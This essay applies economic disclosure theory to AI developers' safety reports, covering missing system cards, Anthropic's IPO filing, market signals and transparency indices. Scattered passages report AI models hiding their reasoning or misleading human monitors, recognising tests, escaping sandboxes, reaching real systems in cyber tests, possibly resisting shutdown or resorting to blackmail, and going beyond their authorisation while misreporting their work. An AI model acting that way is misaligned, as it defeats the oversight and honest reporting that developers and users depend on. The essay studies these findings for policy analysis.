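Something similar could happen with a safety test. Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous, as in the earlier example, and that customers will buy a model only if the chance of danger is no more than 5%. The best test for developers passes every safe model and about 47% of the dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 models, 900 safe and 47 dangerous ones pass, so a model that passes has just under a 5% chance of being dangerous and customers will buy it. A perfect test would reduce sales from 947 to 900. Developers who could choose freely would therefore prefer the weaker test, even if they published every result.

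Unraveling does not strengthen weak evidence, because it only makes firms publish the evidence they have. Readers therefore need to ask how the developer chose the test.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the prosecutor commits to the investigation in advance and reports whatever it finds. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, dropped part of this assumption. In their model, the sender publicly commits to one experiment but can then run others in private and disclose only the outcomes it likes. Readers know this and discount what they see. If readers are unsure enough about how many extra experiments the sender can run, and the sender could gain by selecting among them, it is worse off than if it could promise not to run them.

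If readers know that the sender can run at most five more experiments, the suspicion disappears, because the sender can run five uninformative ones and publish them all to prove that it is withholding nothing. An AI developer can't do this, because it can run a test thousands of times with different prompts, and outsiders don't know when it would stop. Dai and colleagues take their main example from drug companies, which register some trials in advance but can run more after a drug is on the market. Merck delayed the release of trial data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems.

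### Readers who give silence the benefit of the doubt

The remaining condition concerns readers, who have to be sceptical for the argument to get started. Suppose that a share n of them take silence to mean average safety, and keep valuing silent firms at 50. The others work out the correct average for silent firms. If a firm cares about the average estimate across all readers, the cutoff is the score at which

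c = n × 50 + (1 − n) × c/2, so c = 100n / (1 + n).

If a fifth of readers are credulous, firms below about 17 stay silent. If half are credulous, the cutoff rises to about 33. So the effect is large even when most readers understand the game.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory with a simple laboratory game. A sender had private information and could reveal or withhold it, and a receiver then had to act. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts at its first step. But they did not go on to disclose everything, because many receivers were not suspicious enough of senders who revealed nothing. Senders seem to have anticipated this, since how much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average.

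Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion among receivers who did not get repeated feedback. Receivers who play the game many times and see the hidden information afterwards might learn to be suspicious. Most people who choose an AI model are more like the receivers without feedback, because they rarely find out what a developer left out.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent experiment with a simulated market for AI systems, described in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*. Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. The good systems were right 90% of the time, and the bad ones, which economists call lemons, were right 15% of the time.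 Each correct answer earned 30 coins.

Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group, and participants did not know how many. Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others got partial disclosure, meaning they also saw an accuracy score. A low score always indicated a lemon, but a third of the lemons had high scores, much as a model can do well on a benchmark and badly in practice. One further group, with nine lemons, got full disclosure and could identify the good system with certainty.

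| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a system with a high score is good | Extra coins per task (ten decisions) from partial disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 36.4 |
| 6 | 67% | 23.8 |
| 9 | 25% | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

Partial disclosure did not significantly change how often people delegated, but it helped them choose better systems when they did. With six lemons and partial disclosure, they earned about as much as they would have with three lemons and no information. With nine lemons, the score helped little. People without full disclosure should hardly have delegated in that market, but they delegated 988 of 3,000 decisions.

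Full disclosure raised earnings by 91.4 coins per task. But people who could see which system was 90% accurate delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, which cost them an average of 147 coins over the session. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and a lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons.

The experimenters decided what to disclose, so the study does not test whether sellers would have published the scores voluntarily, and a missing score was not evidence of a bad one. The study is more useful as a test of how people judge systems they know little about. Without disclosure, participants overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Their guesses barely improved over 30 rounds, even though they saw whether each answer was right. A firm with bad results benefits when estimates stay near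 the middle. The theory requires readers to keep lowering their estimate of a silent firm, but these participants would probably have stopped well before zero.

### Which conditions hold for AI developers

The condition that outsiders know what evidence a developer has is probably the least well met. Outsiders know that the largest developers test their models, but they don't know which tests a developer ran, how hard it tried or which results it left out. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) argues that developers may have incentives to go further and prevent evidence of risk from being produced, or hide or distort it. The paper draws on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to describe four kinds of practice. A company can influence what research people do, control who sees the results, shape how far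 others trust the evidence, or avoid acknowledging a risk.

Unraveling addresses only one of these, control over who sees the results, and only where readers know that results exist. It doesn't address research that a company never commissions. It also fails if a company persuades readers that unfavourable evidence is unreliable, because they will then stop treating its absence as a bad sign. Ezell and Bucknall's categories describe what could go wrong, but parallels with tobacco do not establish how often AI developers do any of it.

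Some results are harder or riskier to disclose than others. A developer that has already run its tests can write up the results with fairly little effort, and reporting how often a model cheats reveals little to rivals. A detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen could be dangerous. The theory therefore gives more reason for suspicion when a developer omits a cheating rate than when it omits a laboratory protocol.

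Readers also have to agree on what counts as good news, which is easy to assume only if safety is treated as a single score. A high score on a hacking test worries a regulator but may attract a security company. A developer might present the same result as an achievement in one document and as a risk in another, and silence about it could mean the model was too capable or not capable enough.

There is also a good case that silence can hurt developers. Rivals employ people who know which tests are standard and notice when a report is missing, and a developer's own staff can talk to journalists. In November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that some unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly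 Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* (2026), some insiders argued that new training should stop, and Democratic politicians called for more oversight. A developer that expects such leaks has a reason to publish bad news first, on its own terms.

Developers sometimes announce bad news. In September 2026 OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). This is better evidence that developers will be frank about a model they are not selling than that fear of what outsiders will infer from silence makes them frank about the models they sell. The *Wall Street Journal* was the first to report the decision, and a company loses fewer sales by criticising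 a model that nobody can buy. The announcement also made OpenAI's standards look high.

Customers seem to be the weakest source of pressure to disclose. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* (2026) reports that only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813, though the companies may have tested them privately. Models from some of these companies, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, are popular worldwide. If customers had taken silence as a bad sign, as they should under the theory, many more of these releases would have come with results.

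The more common silence is, the less readers can learn from it. Suppose again that 10% of models are dangerous, and that developers publish only good results. If they publish results for 4% of safe models, roughly the rate in the Chinese sample, silence should raise a reader's estimate of danger only from 10% to 10.4%. If they publish results for 90% of safe models, silence should raise it to 53%. A missing report is therefore much stronger evidence of danger when nearly all of a company's competitors publish.

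### Late and missing system cards

American developers have often released models before publishing a card, or without one. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, calling it its most capable model yet, and had still not published a card two weeks later. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke commitments Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google published a card in mid-April. That month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying that it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. That may have been reasonable, but readers had to accept the company's judgement about a model whose test results they couldn't see.

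Grok 4 is a better test of the theory because outsiders learned that there were results to publish. Elon Musk's company xAI released the model in July 2025 without a safety report, which Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted with Musk's long-standing warnings about AI. According to the article, Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had run tests of dangerous capabilities, but he did not give the results. xAI had also signed commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about its models' capabilities and risks.

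After Hendrycks's statement, readers could no longer assume that xAI had no test results to publish. Publishing a summary would have taken little effort, and the other leading American developers had published at least some safety information about their most powerful models. Grossman and Milgrom's theory implies that readers should have concluded that the results were probably unflattering, or that the tests were too weak to impress anyone. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless" and publicly wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Marks worked for a competitor, which may have sharpened the criticism, but the theory relies on this kind of pressure from rivals.

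xAI published a card in August, about six weeks after the release. It may have been responding to the criticism, or it may simply have been slow. Either way, its silence covered the weeks in which the model was newest and many customers were deciding whether to try it. The basic theory has nothing to say about delay, because each firm in it either publishes or doesn't. In practice, a developer can publish late and get some of the benefit of silence together with some of the credit for disclosure.

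There is little sign of a penalty in the meantime. Within a week of the launch, the US Defense Department announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and xAI's had the same $200 million limit as the others despite the missing card. This is weak evidence about how the department viewed the omission, since it had presumably chosen the companies well before Grok 4 came out.

Readers may not notice that a disclosure is missing if the developer has published a similar one. In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day but published a system card only for Thinking. Someone looking for a GPT-5.4 card would have found that one and might well have stopped there. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026) argues that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks that matter to catastrophic risk, including biological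 research and cyberattacks, and that OpenAI had apparently released it without safety tests. OpenAI's Pro models had lacked system cards since at least o3-pro.

The same thing happens with agents, systems that use a model to carry out tasks with tools. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of the agents in one index had their own system cards. Leon Staufer, who led the work, said that many developers focus on the underlying model and publish little or nothing about the safety of the agent built on it. An agent's tools and memory can make it behave quite differently from the model alone, so the model's card doesn't fully describe what a customer is buying.

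The most useful thing a reader can do is look for a specific result that the developer almost certainly has, that would be easy and harmless to publish, and that its competitors do publish. If such a result is missing, the theory gives a good reason to think worse of the model. But suspicion from a few careful readers will not make a developer publish. In the theory, a firm suffers immediately when outsiders have a low estimate of its safety, whereas xAI was able to sell Grok 4 in July without publishing its model card until August.

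## What is lost without a price on safety, and what can stand in for it

When investors lose confidence in a listed company, its share price falls the same day. Readers' confidence in a model's safety has no comparable measure. For years the best-known AI developers had no share price either, but Anthropic has had one since 19 November 2026. This makes it easier to see how a share price helps people who rely on disclosures, and how little of that price reflects safety.

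### What a price does for readers

Hardly anyone can judge a whole system card. One reader may know about viruses and another about software flaws, and neither knows how much the other's part matters. If both trade on what they know, the price combines their judgments in a single unit. Without a price, a reader of the Mythos 5.2 card has to decide alone whether fewer sandbox escapes make up for more hidden evaluation awareness. Traders who disagreed about that would move the price until they settled on a public, though possibly wrong, estimate of how much one offsets the other.

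A price also rewards people who read disclosures and protects those who don't, as in the example of the lawsuit in the footnote. It also leaves a record of how investors reacted. After a company publishes its accounts, economists can run an event study to estimate what the news was worth. If the shares hardly moved on a finding that later cost the company heavily, investors evidently missed it. When a developer publishes a system card, the only record is the reviews, so nobody can tell whether most readers dismissed a finding or never reached it.

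Google's parent company has been publicly traded since 2004, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, since June 2026, but much of their value comes from advertising and rockets. Anthropic mostly sells access to its models, so its share price should respond more to news about them. Anthropic (2026) priced its first public shares at $83. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* puts the company's value at $1.26 trillion to $1.41 trillion for the earlier range of $70 to $78 a share, which implies about $1.5 trillion at $83. OpenAI had also planned to list in 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had postponed the listing to deal with safety concerns.

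The listing gives investors a financial reason to read Anthropic's system cards. Suppose reading one closely costs a fund $5,000 and turns up something worth 0.1% of the share price. If the fund holds $100 million of the shares, that information is worth $100,000 to it. Few people had such a reason when the shares were private and hard to trade.

It is too early to say what this reading has achieved. By 4 December the shares had traded on only 11 days, far too few to estimate how they normally move. Ten days before trading began, Anthropic released the Mythos 5.2 card and the updated filing stating that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Investors who paid $83 could have read both, but their price also reflected everything else about the company. They paid more than the expected range. They may have overlooked the statement about the threshold, or they may have taken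 it as good news, even though it could alarm a safety researcher. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models improve their successors, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

### The case for market discipline

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, argue that investors could still do a good deal to discipline AI developers. In October 2025, when they wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic were both private and so outside the public disclosure system, which they consider one of the few proven systems for assessing corporate risk. The United States set up the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) after the crash of 1929 to run this system, which makes listed companies publish whatever is material. The courts treat a fact as material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important.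 For an event that may never happen, they weigh both its probability and its size.

Once companies publish such facts, auditors, insurers and analysts can use them. Investors can then identify badly run companies and demand a higher return from them. This makes capital more expensive for a developer that takes careless risks, so its managers have a financial reason to take fewer. Strauss and colleagues think this approach suits AI because commercial pressure will shape the technology anyway. Social media, for example, began as a way to keep in touch, but the need to make money turned it into a way of holding people's attention for as long as possible.

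They propose disclosure rules for AI similar to those for cybersecurity. Since 2023, a listed company has had to report a material breach within four business days and describe each year how it manages cybersecurity risks. They believe companies now report breaches faster and more comparably, and appear to put more resources into cybersecurity.

Anthropic's finances somewhat support the argument. The company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, but thezvi puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Unless revenue covers all of those commitments, investors will be able to charge the company more for capital if they come to think it reckless.

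Strauss and colleagues studied what listed companies already disclose by collecting 7,856 AI-related reports on Form 8-K, which a company files when something significant happens between its regular reports. The reports came from 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. A language model classified the tone of those with enough text as positive in 4,952 cases, negative in 1,367 and neutral in 1,121. Most dealt with commercial matters such as licensing agreements and financial results, and safety rarely came up. Many companies filed under a voluntary catch-all category, perhaps because they did not know where AI events belonged. The largest technology companies filed very few reports, with 14 from Amazon, 12 from Meta and 10 from Microsoft in almost three years.

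We would expect these figures if companies announced good news and kept quiet about the rest, but they don't prove that companies do this. Two-thirds of the reports would also be positive if companies reported everything and two-thirds of the significant events were good, and nobody has a list of the incidents that companies should have reported. A small language model's judgement of tone is also a crude measure of whether a company disclosed a risk.

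Strauss and colleagues say that share prices cannot reveal inadequate disclosure, because they incorporate only information the market already has. This is nearly right, though traders can value a company less for its silence, as they should according to the theory of voluntary disclosure, and people with inside knowledge sometimes trade on it. A low price might then reflect a suspicion that something is missing. But outsiders could not learn from the price what was missing, and if nobody was suspicious, the price would look normal.

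The materiality standard is a bigger problem. Under the proposed rules, a company would report an AI incident based on its effect on operations, customers or financial results, not on what the model could do. A company might not have to report a result like Mythos 5's 39% in the sandbox test until it had such an effect. Strauss and colleagues consider the focus on money an advantage. They argue that courts and boards understand money and that the technical thresholds in other proposals are arbitrary. They have a good point about harms that show up in the company's accounts.

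### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus, the main part of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), shows how a leading developer describes danger to investors when the law requires it to. The cover of the statement, filed on 26 October, carries the standard notice that no regulator has passed judgement on the document's accuracy or adequacy, so an official may not have checked its claims about the models.

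The cover also explains who controls the company. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose members have no financial stake will elect a majority of the board. On most other matters, a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) concludes that public shareholders will have no say in how the company is run. Shareholders who dislike its approach to safety can sell, but they can't outvote the founders, so any market discipline has to work through the share price and the cost of capital.

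CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing. Anthropic warns that its models might resist being shut down or resort to blackmail, and that the technology could pose existential risks to humanity. Most of these warnings should hardly change a reader's estimate of how dangerous the models are, because a company that might face lawsuits gains by listing every risk, however safe its products are. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a great many risks.

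A few sentences are more useful because they describe the present. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the September draft that models' possible awareness of its tests "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Lawyers would normally prefer "could create" to "creates". A developer has little to gain from this admission, since it casts doubt on the tests it uses to reassure others. But Anthropic did not say how large the limitation was.

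Two warnings to investors in Anthropic's October filing bear on how to read a system card. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes one, that new abilities may be discovered only after a model is in use. By then, the card has already been published. The other, which appears in *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026), is that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until after it had happened. Two weeks later, the company wrote in the Mythos 5.2 card that it did not believe its models were doubling its rate of progress. Anyone who had read the filing would have given that belief less weight.

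According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic did not disclose in the draft how much it spends on safety research, which is harder to excuse. It had said elsewhere that such work took about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July. It told investors that it believed "the market will reward" safe and reliable systems, but also that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. An investor would need the spending figure to test the first claim.

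In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, complains more broadly that the prospectus presents each harm only as a possible cost to Anthropic. It mentions people's overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of their skills. Bhaskar Chakravorti compares the prospectus with his own register of 103 AI risks, which includes people in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged. Anthropic did not make that algorithm, so it had little reason to mention the case. His objection that the prospectus counts only Anthropic's costs is stronger. He also notes a warning that Anthropic's public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", which gives any developer a reason to be less frank in its system cards.

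thezvi thinks that Anthropic plays the danger down "quite a lot", despite the 93 pages. By his account, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the problem of controlling its models as a fairly ordinary one, because it wants to sound as much as possible like a normal company. The passages that Carpenter quotes support the point about wording. Anthropic warns that a flaw in one model could pass into its successors and compound in ways that are hard to detect, and then gives the consequence as a possible setback to its ability to deploy useful models. But a prospectus is supposed to describe risks to an investment, so the wording alone doesn't show that Anthropic wanted to hide anything. The missing safety budget is better evidence, because nothing about the form prevented Anthropic from including it.

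### Why shareholders see so little of the harm

Suppose a developer publishes a finding that adds 0.1% to the chance of a disaster costing the world $10 trillion. The expected loss is

0.1% × $10 trillion = $10 billion.

Suppose also that the company is worth $1.75 trillion. Its shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so the finding can cost them at most

0.1% × $1.75 trillion = $1.75 billion

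in expectation. That is 0.1% of the share price, or 10 cents on a $100 share. Other people bear the remaining $8.25 billion, and no trader makes money by working that out.

A fall of 0.1% would be too small to notice. If the share's abnormal return typically varies by 1.5 percentage points from day to day, researchers would have to average about 900 such announcements to distinguish the effect from chance, since two standard errors would then be 2 × 1.5 / √900 = 0.1 percentage points.

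The share price can even rise when a finding implies more expected harm. Suppose the finding is that a new model has become much better at research, which also adds 0.5%, or $8.75 billion, to the value of the company's business. After subtracting their expected loss of $1.75 billion, the shareholders are $7 billion better off and the shares rise by 0.4%. Yet the expected harm to the world is $10 billion, which is more than the company's entire gain. Customers might benefit enough to make up the difference, but the shares would rise either way.

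Extinction is the extreme case. thezvi remarks that Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone. A trader who foresaw extinction could not collect on the bet, so no one can profit by correcting a price that leaves out this risk.

Even a clear fall in the shares might have little to do with Anthropic's own models. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning in the filing that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry and lead to sweeping regulation. Anthropic's shares could then fall because of an incident at OpenAI. Share prices are the best guide to harms that are likely to end in court and small enough for the company to pay for, such as a leak of customers' data. They are a poor guide to the risk of a pandemic.

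### Bond yields around model releases

Government bonds might be more revealing, because their prices depend on how people see the future in general and not on one company's profits. If people expect to be much richer in twenty years, they have less reason to save now, and interest rates rise. If they doubt that they will be alive in twenty years, they also have less reason to save, and interest rates rise again. In a common simplified form of the theory, the real interest rate is

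r = δ + λ + γ × g − ½ × γ² × σ².

Here δ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, σ is their uncertainty about that growth, and γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. λ is the yearly probability of an event after which money no longer matters, such as extinction or the arrival of such plenty that nobody needs savings.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term bonds fell around these dates and stayed lower for about six weeks. At some maturities the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points, which is large for such a heavily traded market.

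Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates. They also corrected for having looked at many bonds. Chance alone would produce movements as large as the real ones about 4% of the time in the 15 trading days either side of a release. With a window of 30 days either side, the figure was 13%, so the evidence from the longer window is not strong.

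Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases into two groups using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the 17 releases in the first group and later around the 13 in the second. Yields fell clearly only around the first group. The pattern held, though it was sometimes weaker, when they left out any one, two or three releases. The S&P 500 share index and the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia mostly behaved as they did around the random dates.

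This suggests that investors take the possibility of very powerful AI seriously, but it is hard to derive a price on safety from it. In the formula, yields should rise on worse news about extinction or better news about growth, but they fell. With γ equal to 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have had to lower expected growth by about 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme event (λ) by about 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because the formula multiplies growth by γ. Yields alone don't show which of the two changed, and even a lower λ could reflect either less fear of extinction or less hope of abundance.

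There are other explanations. AI might shift wealth towards rich people, who save more, or improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't distinguish between the explanations with their data.

The timing also makes it hard to measure the effect of a system card. Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the releases, but developers normally publish a card on the day of the release or later. Traders may have heard about the models in advance, but most of them could not yet have read the cards.

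### Insurance and prediction markets

An insurance premium comes closer to a price on harm to others, because liability insurance pays the people a company injures. If an insurer studied a developer's safety evidence and then lowered its premium, others could learn from that without reading the evidence themselves. But insurers cap their payouts. If a policy covers at most $1 billion, an extra 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster adds only about $1 million to the insurer's expected costs, so the premium reflects even less of the harm than the share price does.

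For now, outsiders may not be able to learn much from insurance premiums. Anthropic told investors that a single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might not have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers usually set premiums from long records of past claims, and no such record exists for this kind of disaster. Most companies also do not disclose what they pay for insurance.

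Prediction markets can put a price on almost any question. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if a stated event happens by a stated date, so a price of 12 cents implies a probability of about 12%. Before Anthropic had a share price, thezvi used such markets as a substitute. When news came out that Anthropic's quarterly revenue had grown by 45%, less than people had hoped, the market prices implied that the company had lost about 4% of its value.

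Anyone can also check when a prediction market is wrong. In early September, Polymarket traders gave an 88.5% chance that Anthropic would go public by 31 October, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). It went public on 19 November. Forecasts of 88.5% should fail about one time in nine, so one miss proves little, but the results of a hundred such forecasts would show how far to trust the market.

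A market on whether a model will cause a serious accident by the end of next year could provide the missing record. If the contract rose from 4 cents to 6 cents when a system card came out, readers would know that traders had found something worrying in it. The event would have to be fairly common, or there would be too few cases to judge the market by. Somebody reliable would also have to decide whether it had happened. If the developer's own incident reports settled the bets, the developer could make its model look safer by reporting fewer incidents. Contracts on extinction have the same defect as shares, because nobody could collect the winnings.

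### Why a buyer and a regulator can rank two cards differently

A price puts every piece of news on one scale. Without one, readers could still agree on which developer reports best if system cards could be ranked from most to least informative. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when such a ranking is possible.

Blackwell compared experiments by what people could do with the results. One experiment is at least as good as another for every reader, whatever that reader believes and wants, only if the second is a blurred version of the first. Someone who had the first result could then produce the second by merging categories or adding random errors, without learning anything more about the world. For example, "the model scored 43" is better than "the model scored below 50" because anyone can work out the second statement from the first, but not the first from the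 second.

In most pairs of reports, neither is a blurred version of the other. For example, suppose two developers use different tests. Card A's test flags every dangerous model but also 40% of safe ones. Card B's test flags no safe models but misses 40% of dangerous ones.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a buyer and a regulator each decide which models to accept. Both gain 1 point for each safe model they accept. The buyer loses 3 points for each dangerous one, and the regulator loses 50 because it has to consider harm to everybody.

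| Total points for | No card | Card A | Card B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 600 | 600 | 780 |
| Regulator | 0 | 540 | 0 |

Without a card, the buyer accepts every model and gets 900 − 300 = 600 points. Card A doesn't help, because the buyer still gains by accepting the models with warnings. Of these, 360 are safe and 100 are dangerous, and 360 − 300 is more than zero. With Card B, the buyer rejects the 60 models with warnings, accepts 900 safe ones and 40 dangerous ones, and gets 900 − 120 = 780 points.

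Without a card, the regulator accepts no models, because the 100 dangerous ones would lose it 5,000 points. With Card B it still accepts none, because the 40 dangerous models that the card misses would lose it 2,000 points. With Card A, it can accept the 540 models that have no warning, knowing that all of them are safe.

So each card is very useful, but only to one of the two readers. A clean report on Card A is conclusive, but it doesn't help the buyer, who would have bought the model anyway. Anyone who ranks developers on transparency therefore has to assume, openly or not, whose decisions matter.

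Blackwell's result gives every reader a reason to ask for exact results instead of summaries, because more detail can't hurt a reader who is free to ignore it. Details can hurt other people if someone uses them to build a weapon, and they can bury the important parts, but neither risk justifies reporting a cheating rate only as "low".

### Tests that need no price

Readers can ask which results would change the decision they have to make. The figures for hidden evaluation awareness in the Mythos 5.2 card are hard to use this way because, as cheema complained, they come without an estimate of the effect on behaviour. A high awareness score is harmless if awareness doesn't change how the model behaves, but if it makes the model behave much better in tests, the good results elsewhere in the card mean less than they seem to. A customer can't act on the 43% figure without knowing which is true,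 so an estimate of how much behaviour changes would be more useful than a more precise awareness score.

It also helps if a developer says in advance what would prove it wrong. Traders take a similar risk whenever they trade, because they lose money if they are wrong. Outsiders can't disprove a warning that something "could" happen, or a claim about a threshold they can't locate. The low feasibility scores in the biology exercise for Mythos 5.2 would have been much more convincing if Anthropic had committed in writing beforehand to apply the stricter safeguards if any submission reached, say, 6 out of 10.

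Other people should be able to repeat the test. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic itself has recommended that developers report statistical uncertainty and document their settings so that others can reproduce the results. Small choices, such as the order of the answers in a multiple-choice question, can change a score, and so can luck. If the 1,800 or so sandbox scenarios were independent of one another, the rate of 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 would have a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. Its apparent improvement on Opus 5.5, at 3.3%, is well within that margin, but its improvement on Mythos 5.1, at 21%, is much larger.

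Readers can't rerun most safety tests, but they can ask for records. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that anyone who buys a test should be able to find out whether a fault discovered later affected it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. Irregular, an outside testing firm, traced the incidents that its customers had disclosed to a single problem in one test scenario. Unless a card identifies the test version and settings, readers can't tell whether a problem found later undermines the results they relied on.

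Comparing models requires running the same test under the same conditions, and the test must measure the right thing. As Anthropic put it, "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (an eval is a test of a model). Its example was a model that refuses every question about suicide, which would get a perfect score on a test that counts refusals but would fail the people who most needed help. Keeping a test unchanged for years makes models easier to compare, but developers learn how to do well on it and models learn to recognise it. When introducing a new test, a developer could report results on both the old and new tests for a while, so that readers can see how the two relate.

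Forecasts come closest to replacing the record that a price leaves behind. A developer could publish a probability that outsiders will get past its safeguards within three months, or that its model will damage a customer's files in the first million tasks. Readers could then score each forecast p as (p − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the developer really believes that the probability is q, its expected score is

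(p − q)² + q × (1 − q),

which is lowest when p equals q. Honesty is therefore its best strategy, at least as far as the score is concerned. "Very unlikely" can't be scored at all, because one reader may take it to mean 10% and another 0.1%.

When events are rare, it takes many forecasts to separate good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose that 2 out of 20 events happen. A developer that gave each event a 10% chance has an average squared error of 0.090, and one that gave each a 1% chance has 0.098. The second developer was badly overconfident, but the scores are so close that one event fewer would have reversed their order. Minor failures are more common than disasters, so forecasts of them are more useful for judging a developer's forecasting, even though disasters matter more. Someone outside the company should also decide which events happened, since a developer that predicts few incidents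 and counts them itself can get an excellent score by overlooking some.

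## What the published reports contain and leave out

Several research teams have scored developers' documents against a checklist, reducing hundreds of pages to a mark out of 100 that anyone can compare. But two of these teams ranked the same company at opposite ends of their tables, so readers need to know what the marks measure before relying on them.

### The fall from 58 to 41

Researchers from Stanford and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that can support many products. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and energy; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover how people use it and how the company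 deals with misuse. Two team members scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time, and companies could dispute the results.

The average score was 40.69. IBM got 95, the highest in the project's history, followed by two smaller companies that also sell mainly to businesses, Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic got 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each.

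The average had been 58 in 2024, under different criteria. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), published in October when this was still the latest edition, reported the fall but advised care in interpreting it because of the change in criteria.

Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, while 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Wan and colleagues made several questions stricter. A company could once earn a point for describing its model's abilities in very broad terms, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Some questions became easier. For example, companies now have to name only their five largest sources of data rather than all of them.

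The way the team collected the answers also changed. In 2024 every company wrote its own report for the Index, and many used it to reveal new facts. In 2025 only seven companies wrote their own, and the team compiled the other six reports, including those on Anthropic and xAI, largely from public sources. The seven self-written reports averaged 54 points, only about four below the 2024 average, while the six compiled by the team averaged 25.

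Companies that agree to write a report are probably more open anyway, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole gap between 54 and 25. On six questions about things that are public by nature, such as terms of use, the companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5, a much smaller difference.

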